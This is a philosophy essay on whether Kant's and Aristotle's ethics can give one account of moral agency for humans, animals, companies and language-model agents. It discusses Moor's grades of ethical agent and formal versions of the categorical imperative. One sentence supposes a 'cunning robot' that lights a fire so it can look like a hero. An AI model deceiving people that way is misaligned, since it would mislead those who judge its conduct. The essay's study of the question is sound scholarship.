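# Can traditional moral theory give one account of moral agency for humans and machines?

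## The question and the terms it uses

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be morally responsible for what one does. Since antiquity, philosophers have studied what this capacity requires, mostly in humans. Aristotle asked when a person acts voluntarily and how habit forms character. Kant meant his moral law to hold for every rational being, but the only rational beings he could observe were human. David Hume traced moral judgment to feeling. The conditions philosophers proposed, including reason, freedom, character and feeling, fit adult humans rather well because philosophers used adult humans as their examples.

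Those conditions are hard to apply to machines. Suppose a theory requires freedom. If freedom means whatever a human will has, the definition rules out every machine before anyone examines one. A looser reading lets machines in, but it changes the requirement. Engineers call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it runs without supervision, while in Kant's ethics a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. Anyone who counts the vacuum cleaner as autonomous in Kant's sense is using Kant's term without his condition. The philosopher Jeffrey White observes in *Autonomous Reboot* that people in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines could make or follow moral decisions, often work with two classes of autonomy, one for natural agents and one for artificial ones.

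Avoiding both begging the question and stretching the theory, if it is possible, would require a comprehensive account of moral agency. Such an account gives one set of conditions that applies in the same sense to natural and artificial agents.

### What "moral agent" can mean

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Some philosophers think that a company is an agent but not a patient, or that a machine without feelings could be. An artificial moral agent is a machine that is a moral agent, or that its designers intend as one. Authors disagree widely about what a machine needs to qualify.

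Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "moral agent". *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) lists eight that philosophers have used, including having obligations, being answerable to others, acting competently in moral matters and deserving praise or blame. Semler objects that standard definitions combine several of these without explaining which ones define the term. Haksar, for instance, defines moral agents as "those expected to meet the demands of morality", then adds duties, accountability, praise and blame, as if these always came together.

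Three of the senses cause most of the confusion: having duties, acting for moral reasons, and being open to blame. A company has a duty to sell safe products, and people blame it when they are dangerous, but it is far from obvious that the company itself, rather than some manager, ever acts for a moral reason. Some animals, by contrast, may act for moral reasons without being open to blame. The philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* ("Can animals be moral?"), argues that some animals are "moral subjects", meaning that moral considerations at least sometimes motivate them, through emotions with identifiable moral content. But he does not think that animals are responsible for what they do. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he recalls that medieval courts tried animals and executed the guilty ones, and he assumes, like most people today, that this was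 silly.

If Rowlands is right, acting for a moral reason is not enough for responsibility, and a theory of moral agency has to explain what the animal lacks. He could be wrong, presumably because a reason that an animal cannot examine or reject is not its own in the relevant sense. A similar dispute arises over machines that produce moral arguments.

Semler defines a moral agent much as above, as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. She also separates the capacity for moral agency from its exercise. A sleeping adult is still a moral agent, though not exercising that capacity. An adult who brakes for a pedestrian purely by reflex may not be exercising it either. The question about machines concerns the capacity, so a single act, such as a decent one by a robot or a thoughtless one by a person, does not settle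 it.

### Four grades of ethical agent

Machine ethics has its own terms for degrees of agency, most of which come from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* distinguishes four grades of agency.

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for exploited children to ride the camels.
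- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations in its design, usually considerations of safety or security. Cockpit devices warn pilots of the ground or of an approaching plane; cash machines check that the money is there and pay out the right amount. Vice can be implicit too: a virus can turn a computer into a "spam zombie" that sends junk mail to a large number of victims.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's examples in 2009 were fictional, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
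- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

Moor recommended the third grade, explicit ethical agents, as the target for robot ethics. He thought that machines might never be full ethical agents, and that implicit ethical agency was too low a standard. He described explicit ethical agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which comes close to saying that they act for moral reasons. He was more cautious in an earlier version of the scheme, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor 2007). There he wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them, and he allowed that explicit and implicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The "as if" means that the third grade covers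 both machines that have moral reasons and machines that only behave as if they do, which are the two cases a theory of moral agency most needs to distinguish.

He argued that this need not worry us. A chess program has no consciousness and, we can suppose, no free will, yet it plays chess well because it receives the right information and processes it properly. He asked why ethics should be different. The argument works if a good act, like a good chess move, is good whoever does it and for whatever reason. Many people think of some moral acts this way, such as food relief, which feeds the hungry whatever the donor's motive. They don't think of others this way, such as apologies, because an apology that the speaker does not mean is hardly an apology.

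Others have criticised the lower grades from the opposite side. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, accepts that there could be moral machines but argues that they would have to be full moral agents, and that modelling moral behaviour is not enough. On the definition used here, that is right about watches and cash machines, which do not act for reasons, but less clearly right about the explicit grade. The scheme has lasted despite these objections, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

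People also cannot reliably judge an agent's grade from its behaviour. White imagines a robot that stops cleaning a house to rescue the neighbour's cat from a fire. If it acted out of concern for the cat, people would have good grounds to call it a moral agent. But a cunning robot might light the fire to look like a hero, and if no fire ever breaks out, a caring robot and an indifferent one may do exactly the same cleaning.

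### Why some people want a single account

Wendell Wallach, who had spent years on the practical side of the problem, argued in 2010 that anyone who tries to build a moral machine soon finds that the available models of human morality are fragmentary. Philosophers and psychologists each tend to study a favourite mechanism, such as reasoning, sentiment or intuition, but a builder needs to know how these mechanisms work together. According to White, Wallach held that a moral agent functions as an "integrated being", whose moral acumen emerges "from a host of cognitive mechanisms", and that the field needs a comprehensive model of how humans reach satisfactory moral decisions, which could serve as a platform for testing theories.

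Wallach asked only for a model of how people make moral decisions, and he did not think a machine must copy human faculties to respond well to moral situations. A complete model of human moral psychology could therefore leave open whether a machine that works differently is a moral agent. White borrows the word "comprehensive" but asks for an account of moral agency that covers both humans and machines. Wallach's project might supply material for such an account, but someone would still have to say which parts of human moral psychology are conditions of agency and which are just how humans happen to exercise it.

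In *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism* (2011), the philosopher Anthony Beavers wanted a theory because he feared that engineering would change what people mean by morality, as computing had already changed what they mean by thinking. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He was roughly right, but Beavers points out that "thinking" lost its connection to thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom in the process, so that he can call his phone smart without taking it to be wise.

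The same thing could happen to morality, in these steps:

1. Engineers try to implement Kant's ethics or utilitarianism and run into trouble, notably the moral frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts bear on a decision.
2. They turn to hybrid and virtue-based designs and judge these by what the machine does. One proposal is a Moral Turing Test, on the model of Turing's test for machine intelligence.
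3. A machine with no conscience, no intentions and no inner life passes.
4. An inner life then looks like one way of being a moral agent and no longer a requirement, so the line between explicit and full ethical agents disappears.
5. Responsibility shrinks to causal responsibility, that is, to the question of which part of the system produced the result.

The end state is what Beavers calls ethical nihilism, in which conscience, duty and intention drop out of ethics because machines behave well enough without them. Moor already hints at the last step when he suggests that people could hold a robot causally responsible for what it did and then repair it, though he says this only of robots that are not full ethical agents. Beavers worries that this restriction will not hold.

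The argument is weak at the move from step 3 to step 4. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, but no one concludes that birds could do without them. If a machine gets good results without a conscience, it follows that conscience is dispensable only if moral agency consists entirely in getting good results. The test in step 2 assumes that it does. A critic can reject the test on the grounds that it measures competence, but then needs either another standard for machines or separate standards for machines and humans. Separate standards would bring back the double vocabulary that White complained of. Beavers may be wrong that nihilism follows but still right that the lack of a theory encourages it.

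*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, also by Beavers, starts from the premise that for Kant the moral law appears as an "ought" only to a being that could do wrong. A genuinely Kantian robot would also have to be able to do wrong. Beavers argues that no one can morally want such a robot, so we should want one that merely simulates moral behaviour. He then asks why we should want anything more of human beings, and treats the question as an embarrassment for Kant. One could also answer that people are not products, and that nobody is in a position to choose simulated morality on their behalf.

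White sees three possible responses. The first is to reinterpret traditional ethics so that it yields a comprehensive account of moral agency, covering both artificial and natural agents. White does this himself, drawing on Aristotle and Kant, partly in answer to Ryan Tonkens, who argued that building a Kantian machine would break Kant's own moral law. The second is to "muddle through", a phrase White takes from Thomas Powers, who would have engineers experiment with existing ethical frameworks instead of waiting for a theory. The third is to give up on the possibility of a comprehensive account, though someone who does so can still offer separate accounts of humans and machines.

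### Four tests

What would a comprehensive account have to do in order to succeed? The disputes so far suggest four tests.

1. It applies the same conditions, in the same sense, to every candidate.
2. It sorts the clear cases correctly.
3. It explains why meeting the conditions makes a being responsible for what it does.
4. It does not empty morality of what made it matter.

A definition can easily pass some of these tests and fail the others. Defining a moral agent as anything whose behaviour helps or harms people treats all candidates alike, but it counts the digital watch as an agent. Defining a moral agent as an adult human of sound mind excludes the watch, pets and infants, and keeps the words in a single sense throughout. But this definition does not explain why age and species should make anyone answerable, so it fails the third test, and it assumes an answer to the question about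 machines. Beavers feared another account, in which a moral agent is whatever reliably does what a good person would do. That account cannot distinguish someone who keeps a promise out of conscience from someone who keeps it out of fear, provided that both are reliable.

In the first test, a term can apply in "the same sense" to things that work by different mechanisms, as "fly" does to birds and aeroplanes. The second test relies on present opinion about who is clearly a moral agent, and such opinion has been badly wrong before. White mentions how the colonial West treated indigenous peoples. An account may therefore overturn a clear case, but it should have a good argument for doing so. The fourth test is the most open to dispute. A utilitarian may say that morality matters because of how well lives go, and that conscience is valuable only because it helps them go well. It would be unfair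 to fail a theory merely for giving conscience a lesser role. A fair version of the test would require a theory that drops a traditional concept to identify what serves that concept's function instead.

### Five test agents

Five agents will serve as trial cases for every account.

The first is a competent adult, whom any serious theory has to count as a moral agent. A theory has gone wrong if its conditions for agency are so idealized that ordinary adults rarely meet them.

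The second is a three-year-old child. Semler says toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. That is the usual view, but the usual reason fits a three-year-old poorly, since she may know that hitting is wrong, protest when someone else does it, and say sorry. Parents scold her partly so that she becomes someone they can later blame in earnest. An account of moral agency should explain both why she is not yet responsible and what changes as she grows up.

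The third case is the dog. Most people agree that dogs are not responsible for what they do, so the dog clearly fails that half of the definition. Whether it meets the other half is disputed, because it is an open question whether dogs ever act for moral reasons. If Rowlands is right about moral subjects, some animals do.

The fourth, a company, has no feelings of its own. Semler notes that theories of group agency often count corporations as moral agents without holding that they are conscious, but also that a corporation's members are conscious. This makes corporations an imperfect precedent for machines, because someone who thinks that moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be in a state) can reply that the employees supply it.

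The last is a language-model agent that can use tools. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a web browser, a programming environment, an e-mail account or other software. By 2026 such an agent can take a goal in ordinary language, break it into steps and carry them out, often without a person approving each one. It can also discuss the ethics of the task, cite principles on both sides, and give reasons for refusing. Semler grants that some existing AI systems use concepts, including moral ones, accurately and appropriately, but she does not say that they possess them. Possessing a concept might require more, such as systematicity, which means that a thinker who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

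There is no agreed verdict on the company or the language-model agent, so the second test cannot count for or against a theory in those cases. A theory can still reach a verdict on them by the same reasoning it used for the adult and the child.

The language-model agent also casts doubt on an older test of ethical competence. Moor thought the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence was to ask it for justifications. If these were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, the robot's competence in that area would be established. He thought the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious obstacle. A language model, however, has learned from text that includes an enormous number of human justifications. If it gives a persuasive one, it may have grasped the reasons or only absorbed how people write when they give them, and we cannot tell which from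 the justification alone.

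## A machine that applies Kant's test of maxims

Kant's moral theory looks like the easiest of the traditional theories to program, because it centres on a procedure for checking whether everyone could act on the principle you are about to act on. It also looks like a good candidate for a single account of moral agency in humans and machines. Kant meant his moral law for every rational being, so his conditions for moral agency should not need rewriting for machines. It is much less clear that a machine running the procedure would meet those conditions.

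### What Kant requires of an agent

For Kant, a being has a will if it can act on its own idea of a rule. A stone falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of that law. Someone who repays a loan because she thinks people should repay their debts is acting on a principle. A maxim, in Kant's terms, is the principle a person actually acts on. A full statement of a maxim includes what she does, in what circumstances, and for what purpose.

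Kant calls a will heteronomous when it takes its principles from something other than its own reason, such as an inclination or someone's orders. A will is autonomous, meaning that it gives itself the law, when it adopts a principle because its own reason finds that the principle could hold for everyone.

A being with duties must also be open to temptation, as Beavers's argument about the Kantian robot assumed. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quote passages in which Kant compares human choice with that of animals and God. Impulse compels an animal, but it affects a human being without compelling her, so she can still act on principle. A "holy will" such as God's follows the moral law by its nature, so the word "ought" does not apply to it.

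To act from duty is to do the right thing because it is right. People who seldom manage this are still moral agents, because they have the capacity.

Kant states his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, in several versions. The formula of universal law requires us to act only on a maxim that we can also will as a law for everyone. The formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

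As Olson points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), you "can will" a maxim if you can imagine everyone acting on it without contradiction, whereas the Golden Rule is about how you would want others to act. If a maxim could not work at all in a world where everyone acted on it, Kantians call this a contradiction in conception. A contradiction in the will occurs when such a world is possible but a rational agent could not will it. Kant's example is a world in which nobody helps anybody. It could exist, but everyone in it would at some point need help, which they had willed that nobody give.

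### Three ways to compute the test

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, Powers (2011) considered how a computer might apply the universal law test. He thought rule-based theories were promising because computers handle rules well. He described what such a machine would need but did not build one. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, note that he did not give a detailed formalization.

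The false promise, another of Kant's examples, shows how Powers's three versions differ. Suppose Karli needs money to travel. She considers promising to repay a loan from her friend Jan, though she does not intend to repay it.

The simplest version checks only for consistency. The program universalizes one maxim at a time and sorts it as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by whether a contradiction results. Karli's maxim becomes "everyone who needs money makes a false promise to repay". That sentence does not contradict itself. The program could list a million people who need money and record a false promise for each of them without contradiction. The trouble comes from how lenders would react, and the program has no information about lenders.

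Powers had already warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers 2005) that such a test might be vacuous, because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. It could also forbid harmless ones. Two people cannot both follow the maxim "I will always be the last through the door", but no one thinks this courtesy immoral.

In the version he called commonsense practical reasoning, Powers would give the program rules about how the world usually works. Karli's case might need two: people who are often cheated stop believing promises to repay, and lenders don't lend when they don't believe the promise. The program can then work out that if everyone in need of money made false promises, lenders would stop believing them and Karli would get nothing, which makes her maxim self-defeating.

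Rules like these have exceptions. One broken promise does not end the practice of promising, and a pawnbroker who holds your watch as security may lend you money even if he doesn't believe your promise to repay it. So the program needs a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel a conclusion that was reasonable until then. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) mentions a version of the categorical imperative written in such a logic.

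Choosing the rules is harder. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, takes an example from Powers. Kant's argument against suicide from self-love relies on an extra premise, that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Yet even Kant might allow someone to give up her life to save people she loves. Powers doubted that anyone could state such premises and their exceptions in a form that a machine could use. The extra premises also raise a philosophical problem, because each one settles part of the moral question that the formula was supposed to settle.

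On the coherence version, the program checks a new maxim against the ones it already accepts, much as a person checks a surprising report against her beliefs and adjusts them if they conflict. Logicians call the theory of such adjustments belief revision. Suppose Karli's existing maxims are to keep her word and not to deceive her friends. The false promise conflicts with both, so if the program protects older maxims, it rejects the new one. But logic alone would equally allow Karli to adopt the false promise and drop the other two. And the false promise doesn't conflict with the maxims of a swindler who aims to take what he can get and trust nobody. A Kantian will rightly reply that each of the swindler's maxims should already have failed the universal law test, but the programmer would then need one of the other versions to apply that test. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*,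 it is also unclear how a machine could carry out the update.

### Maxims that are too narrow

Whichever version the programmer chooses, someone has to state the maxim first, and they can cheat by making it very specific. Suppose Karli submits the maxim "If my name is Karli, it is the first Tuesday in October and I need money to visit Lisbon, I will make a false promise to repay." Its universal form covers perhaps two or three people. If all of them lied that Tuesday, lenders would still trust everyone else, so the lies would work and the maxim would pass the test.

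Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. It arises for any version of the test in which maxims include circumstances, such as the one Singh (2022) wrote for a computer in *Automated Kantian Ethics*. The usual reply is that the test applies to the principle Karli understands herself to be acting on, and the Lisbon maxim is not that principle. Her name and the date play no part in why she lies, and she would do the same on Wednesday.

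I think the reply is correct, but it requires someone to know what the real maxim is. Karli may be fooling herself about it. A program that receives a maxim from a user has even less evidence, because the maxim is not about the program's own motives.

Singh found that the universal law formula becomes inconsistent if it covers badly formed maxims, which could not represent any action, and so restricts it to well-formed ones. This restriction does not exclude Karli's Lisbon maxim, which describes a possible action.

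### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson, whose paper Karli and Jan come from, has developed a more complete formal version, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It uses what Kantians call the practical contradiction interpretation, under which a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on the maxim. Unlike Singh, Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim, partly to prevent tailoring.

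The logic needs a maxim, stated as an action and a purpose, and background facts. It also contains a few rules about rational willing. An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, and does not will its opposite. If she acts for a purpose, she takes her action to be a cause of it. She also has to be alive to will anything.

Olson's proof for the false promise goes roughly like this:

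1. Karli's maxim is to make Jan a false promise in order to have money to travel.
2. Variables replace the names, which gives a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone.
3. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money (a background fact). Under the law, then, that person makes a false promise.
4. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones (another background fact). So nobody believes them.
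5. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it (the last background fact). So Karli's promise will not get her the money.
6. In acting on her maxim, however, Karli takes her promise to be a way of getting the money. She wills both that it works and that it does not, so the maxim is impermissible.

As Olson intended, the proof does not assume that lying is wrong. Many earlier systems started from rules such as "do not lie" and "do no harm". A rule against harm forbids a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient unless someone adds an exception. Olson's logic permits the surgery because cutting would still save the patient if everyone with that purpose did it. It forbids making the same cut to get rid of a rival for a job.

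But the fourth step has a problem, because its background fact, read literally, means that a single liar anywhere destroys all trust in promises. Since liars exist, no promise would get anyone a loan. Even an honest borrower's maxim would then be contradictory, because she too takes her promise to be a way of getting the money. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few". A programmer would then have to specify how many liars it takes to destroy trust, which depends on how lenders behave rather than on logic.

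In the proof about helping others, Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so as to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, and everyone needs help at some time to stay alive. If her maxim were a universal law, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive, but she has to be alive to will anything. Olson classes this as a contradiction in the will and derives a duty to help someone. But every duty in this logic is attached to a purpose, so the proof strictly establishes a duty to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*, and Kant would hardly have called helping for that purpose acting from duty.

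People still have to supply a good deal of judgement before the proofs can start. Olson assumes that a correctly described maxim is already available, and admits that this is a serious limitation. If "Karli murders Jan" is redescribed as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is also true, the maxim may pass the test. The Kant scholars Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description takes moral judgement. "Murder" is a moral word, so whoever types it in has already made part of that judgement. Someone also has to choose the background facts, and deciding which facts are relevant is the frame problem that Beavers raised.

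### Conformity with duty

Suppose an engineer connects Olson's logic to a robot, so that the robot does only what passes the test. Would the robot be a moral agent?

Kant describes a merchant who charges a child the same price as anyone else because a reputation for fair dealing is good for business. The merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Manna and Nath rank today's AI systems with the merchant, or slightly below, since the merchant could at least have acted from duty.

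If honesty stopped paying, the merchant might start to cheat, but the robot would go on refusing to make false promises, and the test would correctly explain why. That consistency is not enough for a Kantian, since a printed price list also shows the same price to a child as to anyone else. A Kantian wants to know whether the robot takes the failure of a maxim as a reason against acting on it or merely stops when a maxim fails.

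If the engineer reversed the test by mistake, so that the robot acted only on maxims that fail, it would make false promises as steadily as it had refused them before. Olson objects that earlier systems could not criticise their built-in rules, but the universal law formula is also a built-in rule, and nothing in the logic allows a robot to question it. Karli can ask why she should care about universal laws. Kant answers that the law comes from her own reason, and she can consider whether he is right.

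Powers did not claim that a machine would meet this standard. The summary of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* describes the aim as a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation" and adds that many humans may do no better. On Kant's view, though, those humans could do better, and that capacity makes them agents. Powers also thought a machine would have an advantage because it has no weakness of will and always does what it concludes it ought to do. For Kant that is a doubtful advantage, since a being that nothing could tempt would have no duties.

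### True autonomy, and what a person is

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, use a Kantian idea of autonomy. On this idea, ethical constraints are part of autonomy itself, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. They think the fear that autonomous machines will turn against us rests on a mistaken idea of autonomy as the power to set one's own agenda free of outside constraints, including ethical ones.

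On one reconstruction of the reasoning, an autonomous agent acts for reasons, and reasons are general. If needing money justifies Karli in making a false promise, it justifies anyone in her position in doing the same. She is therefore committed to a world in which everyone in her position lies, and in that world her plan fails. So she does not have the reason she thought she had. A machine that lied whenever lying was useful would be, in this sense, less autonomous than an honest one.

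The argument may well be sound, but it gives little comfort because it shows at most what a machine would do if it were autonomous in Kant's sense. If a powerful machine pursues a goal without checking whether its reasons are general, Hooker and Kim can deny that it is truly autonomous, but that doesn't make it less dangerous.

Hooker and Kim also worked with Thomas Donaldson to develop principles that a machine might use, and McDonald examines these principles. Neural networks would supply the facts, and the machine would apply three requirements to its plans. It must be rational to believe that a plan could still be carried out if everyone adopted it, that it is consistent with other agents' plans, and that no alternative would produce more utility. The second requirement takes the place of Kant's formula of humanity. For example, you would violate it by pulling a stranger back as she starts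 across an empty street to catch her bus, because your plan and hers cannot both succeed.

McDonald thinks this forbids too much. If two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, their plans conflict, but the one who takes it first has done nothing wrong. He thinks the principles also allow too much. He imagines car buyers who agree to a contract under which the car unlocks only if they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. Everyone could sign such a contract, the buyers have consented, and utility is as high as it can be. McDonald still holds that the contract is wrong, because each buyer treats her future self merely as a means.

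In another of McDonald's cases, all drivers agree that when a crash is unavoidable, a car may veer into a smaller number of pedestrians to save the people inside. He says this uses the pedestrians merely as means. I am less sure, because the car would save its passengers just as well if the pavement were empty. The pedestrians are in the way, and harming them is not obviously the same as using them.

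His main objection is that the formula of humanity requires a machine to recognise persons, and to tell using someone from *merely* using someone. He argues that this takes ethical insight, which object recognition cannot replace. Software could learn to separate humans from non-humans perfectly and still have no grasp of what a person is in the moral sense. Philosophers themselves disagree about what makes someone a person. Kant explains it by autonomy, Harry Frankfurt by desires about one's own desires, and Peter Singer would include some animals and exclude some humans. Lindner and Bentzen wrote a program for the humanity formula, but Olson objects that it depends on an informal and subjective notion of how actions affect people.

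Some of McDonald's case is now out of date. In 2022 he doubted that machines could imagine a world in which everyone steals watches, or say what people take to justify their actions. A current language model can do both in fluent prose. It can also use the word "person" much as people do, including their disagreements about it. McDonald could answer that recognising a person involves valuing her, and that using the word correctly is no evidence that a model does so. He would be right, but talking well about human dignity is no evidence that a human does so either. And if moral agency required recognising persons reliably, the colonists who failed to see indigenous people as persons would not have been moral agents, and nobody could blame them.

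### Freedom and feeling

Manna and Nath deny that a machine could be a Kantian agent. Their main argument is that Kantian agency requires free will, which Kant understood as the power to begin something new, independently of natural causes. They argue that AI systems lack this power because they are deterministic and cannot go beyond their programming.

They add that a programmer who encodes the categorical imperative turns it into a hypothetical one, since programs consist of if-then commands that serve a goal. This seems confused to me. "If you have made a promise, keep it" can be a categorical imperative even though it has an "if" in it. An imperative is hypothetical when it binds you only because you want something, whether or not the code expresses it as an if-then command.

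The argument from freedom is more serious, but it is hard to confine to machines. Kant believed that every human action, considered as an event in time, follows from earlier events by natural laws, but that the same action could be free when considered as the work of reason. If natural causes rule out freedom, then humans are not free either. Otherwise, the fact that a machine's workings are causal does not show that it is unfree. Manna and Nath would need some other ground for considering people's actions, but not machines', as the work of reason. Kant's own ground was each person's awareness of being bound by the moral law, which nobody can observe in another being, human or artificial. It is a further question whether an agent that someone has designed could be free at all.

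The Kant scholar Dieter Schönecker argues that computers have no practical reason because they feel nothing. For Kant, a human being who could not feel something at the thought of doing right or wrong could not be affected by the concept of duty. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that a person wholly without this moral feeling would be morally dead.

Schönecker's view could exclude some humans from moral agency. A severely depressed man who keeps a promise while feeling nothing can still be a moral agent, because he can have the capacity for moral feeling without exercising it at the time. But a psychopath who has never felt guilt or respect and never could would not be a moral agent, even if he could explain exactly why his victims object. Courts usually hold such people responsible. Schönecker can say that the courts are wrong, or that every psychopath has at least a trace of the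 feeling, but the second reply would need evidence.

Kant holds that a being without senses or inclinations could not feel respect for the law, yet he does not conclude that God lacks practical reason. Reason seems to move creatures like us through feeling, but perhaps it could move a different kind of creature in some other way.

### Where Kant's readers disagree

Kant's readers agree that a competent adult is a moral agent and a dog is not. The adult can act from duty, whether or not she does. Impulse determines what the dog does, and even if Rowlands is right that emotions with moral content motivate some animals, Kant would count those emotions as inclinations.

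The three-year-old is a harder case. She has rules and breaks them when tempted, so in that respect she resembles an adult more than she resembles Olson's logic. She is not yet good at judging whether her own reason ("I wanted it") would do for everyone. If Kantian agency is that skill, she acquires it gradually, and it makes sense for her parents to hold her more responsible as she does. A reader of Kant who bases agency on freedom from natural causes, as Manna and Nath do, has trouble explaining what changes, since a will either has that freedom or lacks it.

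A company can write a maxim down as a policy, find that it could not hold for everyone, and withdraw it. Doing so satisfies, or nearly satisfies, the account of reasons in Hooker and Kim's argument. Schönecker also requires feelings, so the company would meet his standard only if its employees' feelings somehow counted as its own.

Kantians disagree most about language-model agents. Manna and Nath's argument rules them out as moral agents, and so does Schönecker's. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, agrees that such systems are not moral agents, because their principles come from outside, but argues that they can still follow Kant's test. People judge a sniffer dog by how well it finds drugs without blaming it when it misses some, and Sanwoolu thinks they can judge an AI system against Kantian standards in the same way. He also suggests that language models have a working equivalent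 of practical judgement, since they can pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation and put them into a maxim. If so, a model could supply the descriptions that Olson's logic now has to get from people.

On Hooker and Kim's view, much depends on whether the agent's stated maxim actually governs what it does. Engineers could test this to some extent. They could check that the agent's behaviour stays the same when they change the borrower's name or the date, and that it changes when they remove the need for money. An agent whose behaviour followed its stated maxim through many such changes would at least have a maxim of its own, which Karli could not claim of the one about Lisbon. The test would not show that the agent acted from duty, but Kant thought that no one could be certain of that from experience in any single case, even their own.

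## Aristotle's conditions: voluntary action, habit and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle asks separately whether a creature acts voluntarily, whether it chooses, what sort of character it has, and whether it has practical wisdom. A creature can meet one of these conditions without the rest. Kant, by contrast, distinguishes only between beings that can act on principle and beings that cannot, which makes a three-year-old hard to classify. Aristotle's theory is attractive to anyone who wants to place machines among natural agents, because a machine might share something with a dog or a child without sharing everything with an adult.

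### What Aristotle requires

For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if it starts in the agent and the agent knows the particulars, such as what she is doing, to whom and with what. A sailor carried off course by the wind does not go voluntarily, because he contributes nothing to the movement. A man does not voluntarily wound his sparring partner if he thinks his spear has a button on its point. Throwing cargo overboard in a storm is a mixed case. No captain would do it in good weather, but Aristotle counts it as closer to voluntary because the captain moves his own limbs and knows why he is doing it.

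Choice requires more than voluntary action. Aristotle defines it as a desire, reached through deliberation, for something in the agent's power. Deliberation starts from an end and works back to a step the agent can take now. In his example, a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Dogs and children act voluntarily when they pursue what they want, but Aristotle holds that they do not choose. Adults who act on the spur of the moment do not choose either.

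Aristotle holds that character comes from practice. People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Practice also produces bad builders, so a learner usually needs someone who already knows how. This training, called habituation, teaches a child how to behave, and also what to enjoy and what to be ashamed of. A person can do a just act without yet doing it justly. To do it justly, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

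Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the trained ability to see and choose what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle thinks no set of rules could replace it, because general rules go wrong in some cases. When a law gives the wrong result, he wants the decision to fit the facts, just as the soft lead ruler used by the builders of Lesbos bent to fit the stone. He says young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise, because they have too little experience of particular cases.

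Aristotle can explain the three-year-old better than a theory that treats a will as either free or not. She acts voluntarily, so scolding her has a point, but she does not yet choose and her character is still forming. She can become responsible gradually. The dog acts voluntarily but never develops the capacity to choose. Aristotle attaches praise and blame to voluntary acts in general, which taken alone would make the dog open to blame. But he also thinks that choices reveal character better than acts do, and a natural reading is that genuine blame requires choice.

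On Aristotle's account, competent adults make choices and are responsible for them, whether or not they are wise. Even wicked people make choices, and most adults are moral agents though practical wisdom is rare. A machine could therefore also be a moral agent without practical wisdom.

### Habituation and machine learning

Mendieta and Wagner (2024), in *The Aristotelian Robot*, argue that Aristotle's virtue ethics is the most promising way to develop robots that are moral and social agents, and they intend the argument to cover humans too. They say that nobody is born moral and that other people socialise us into morality, a process in which feeling comes before reason. A moral being's feelings are related to some narrative, and narrative also builds a moral "I", a self that is the author of its acts.

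This list does not include being alive, so a robot could perhaps meet every condition, though feeling looks like the hardest. A language model can write a first-person story about remorse on request, and if narrative alone made a moral self, the model would have a separate self for each story it wrote.

Machine learning offers a more concrete comparison with Aristotle. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting many numerical weights until its responses to examples are correct, rather than by writing down what it should do in each case. The network can then respond to new cases too. Like a child's habits, its responses come from repetition, and often nobody can state them as a rule.

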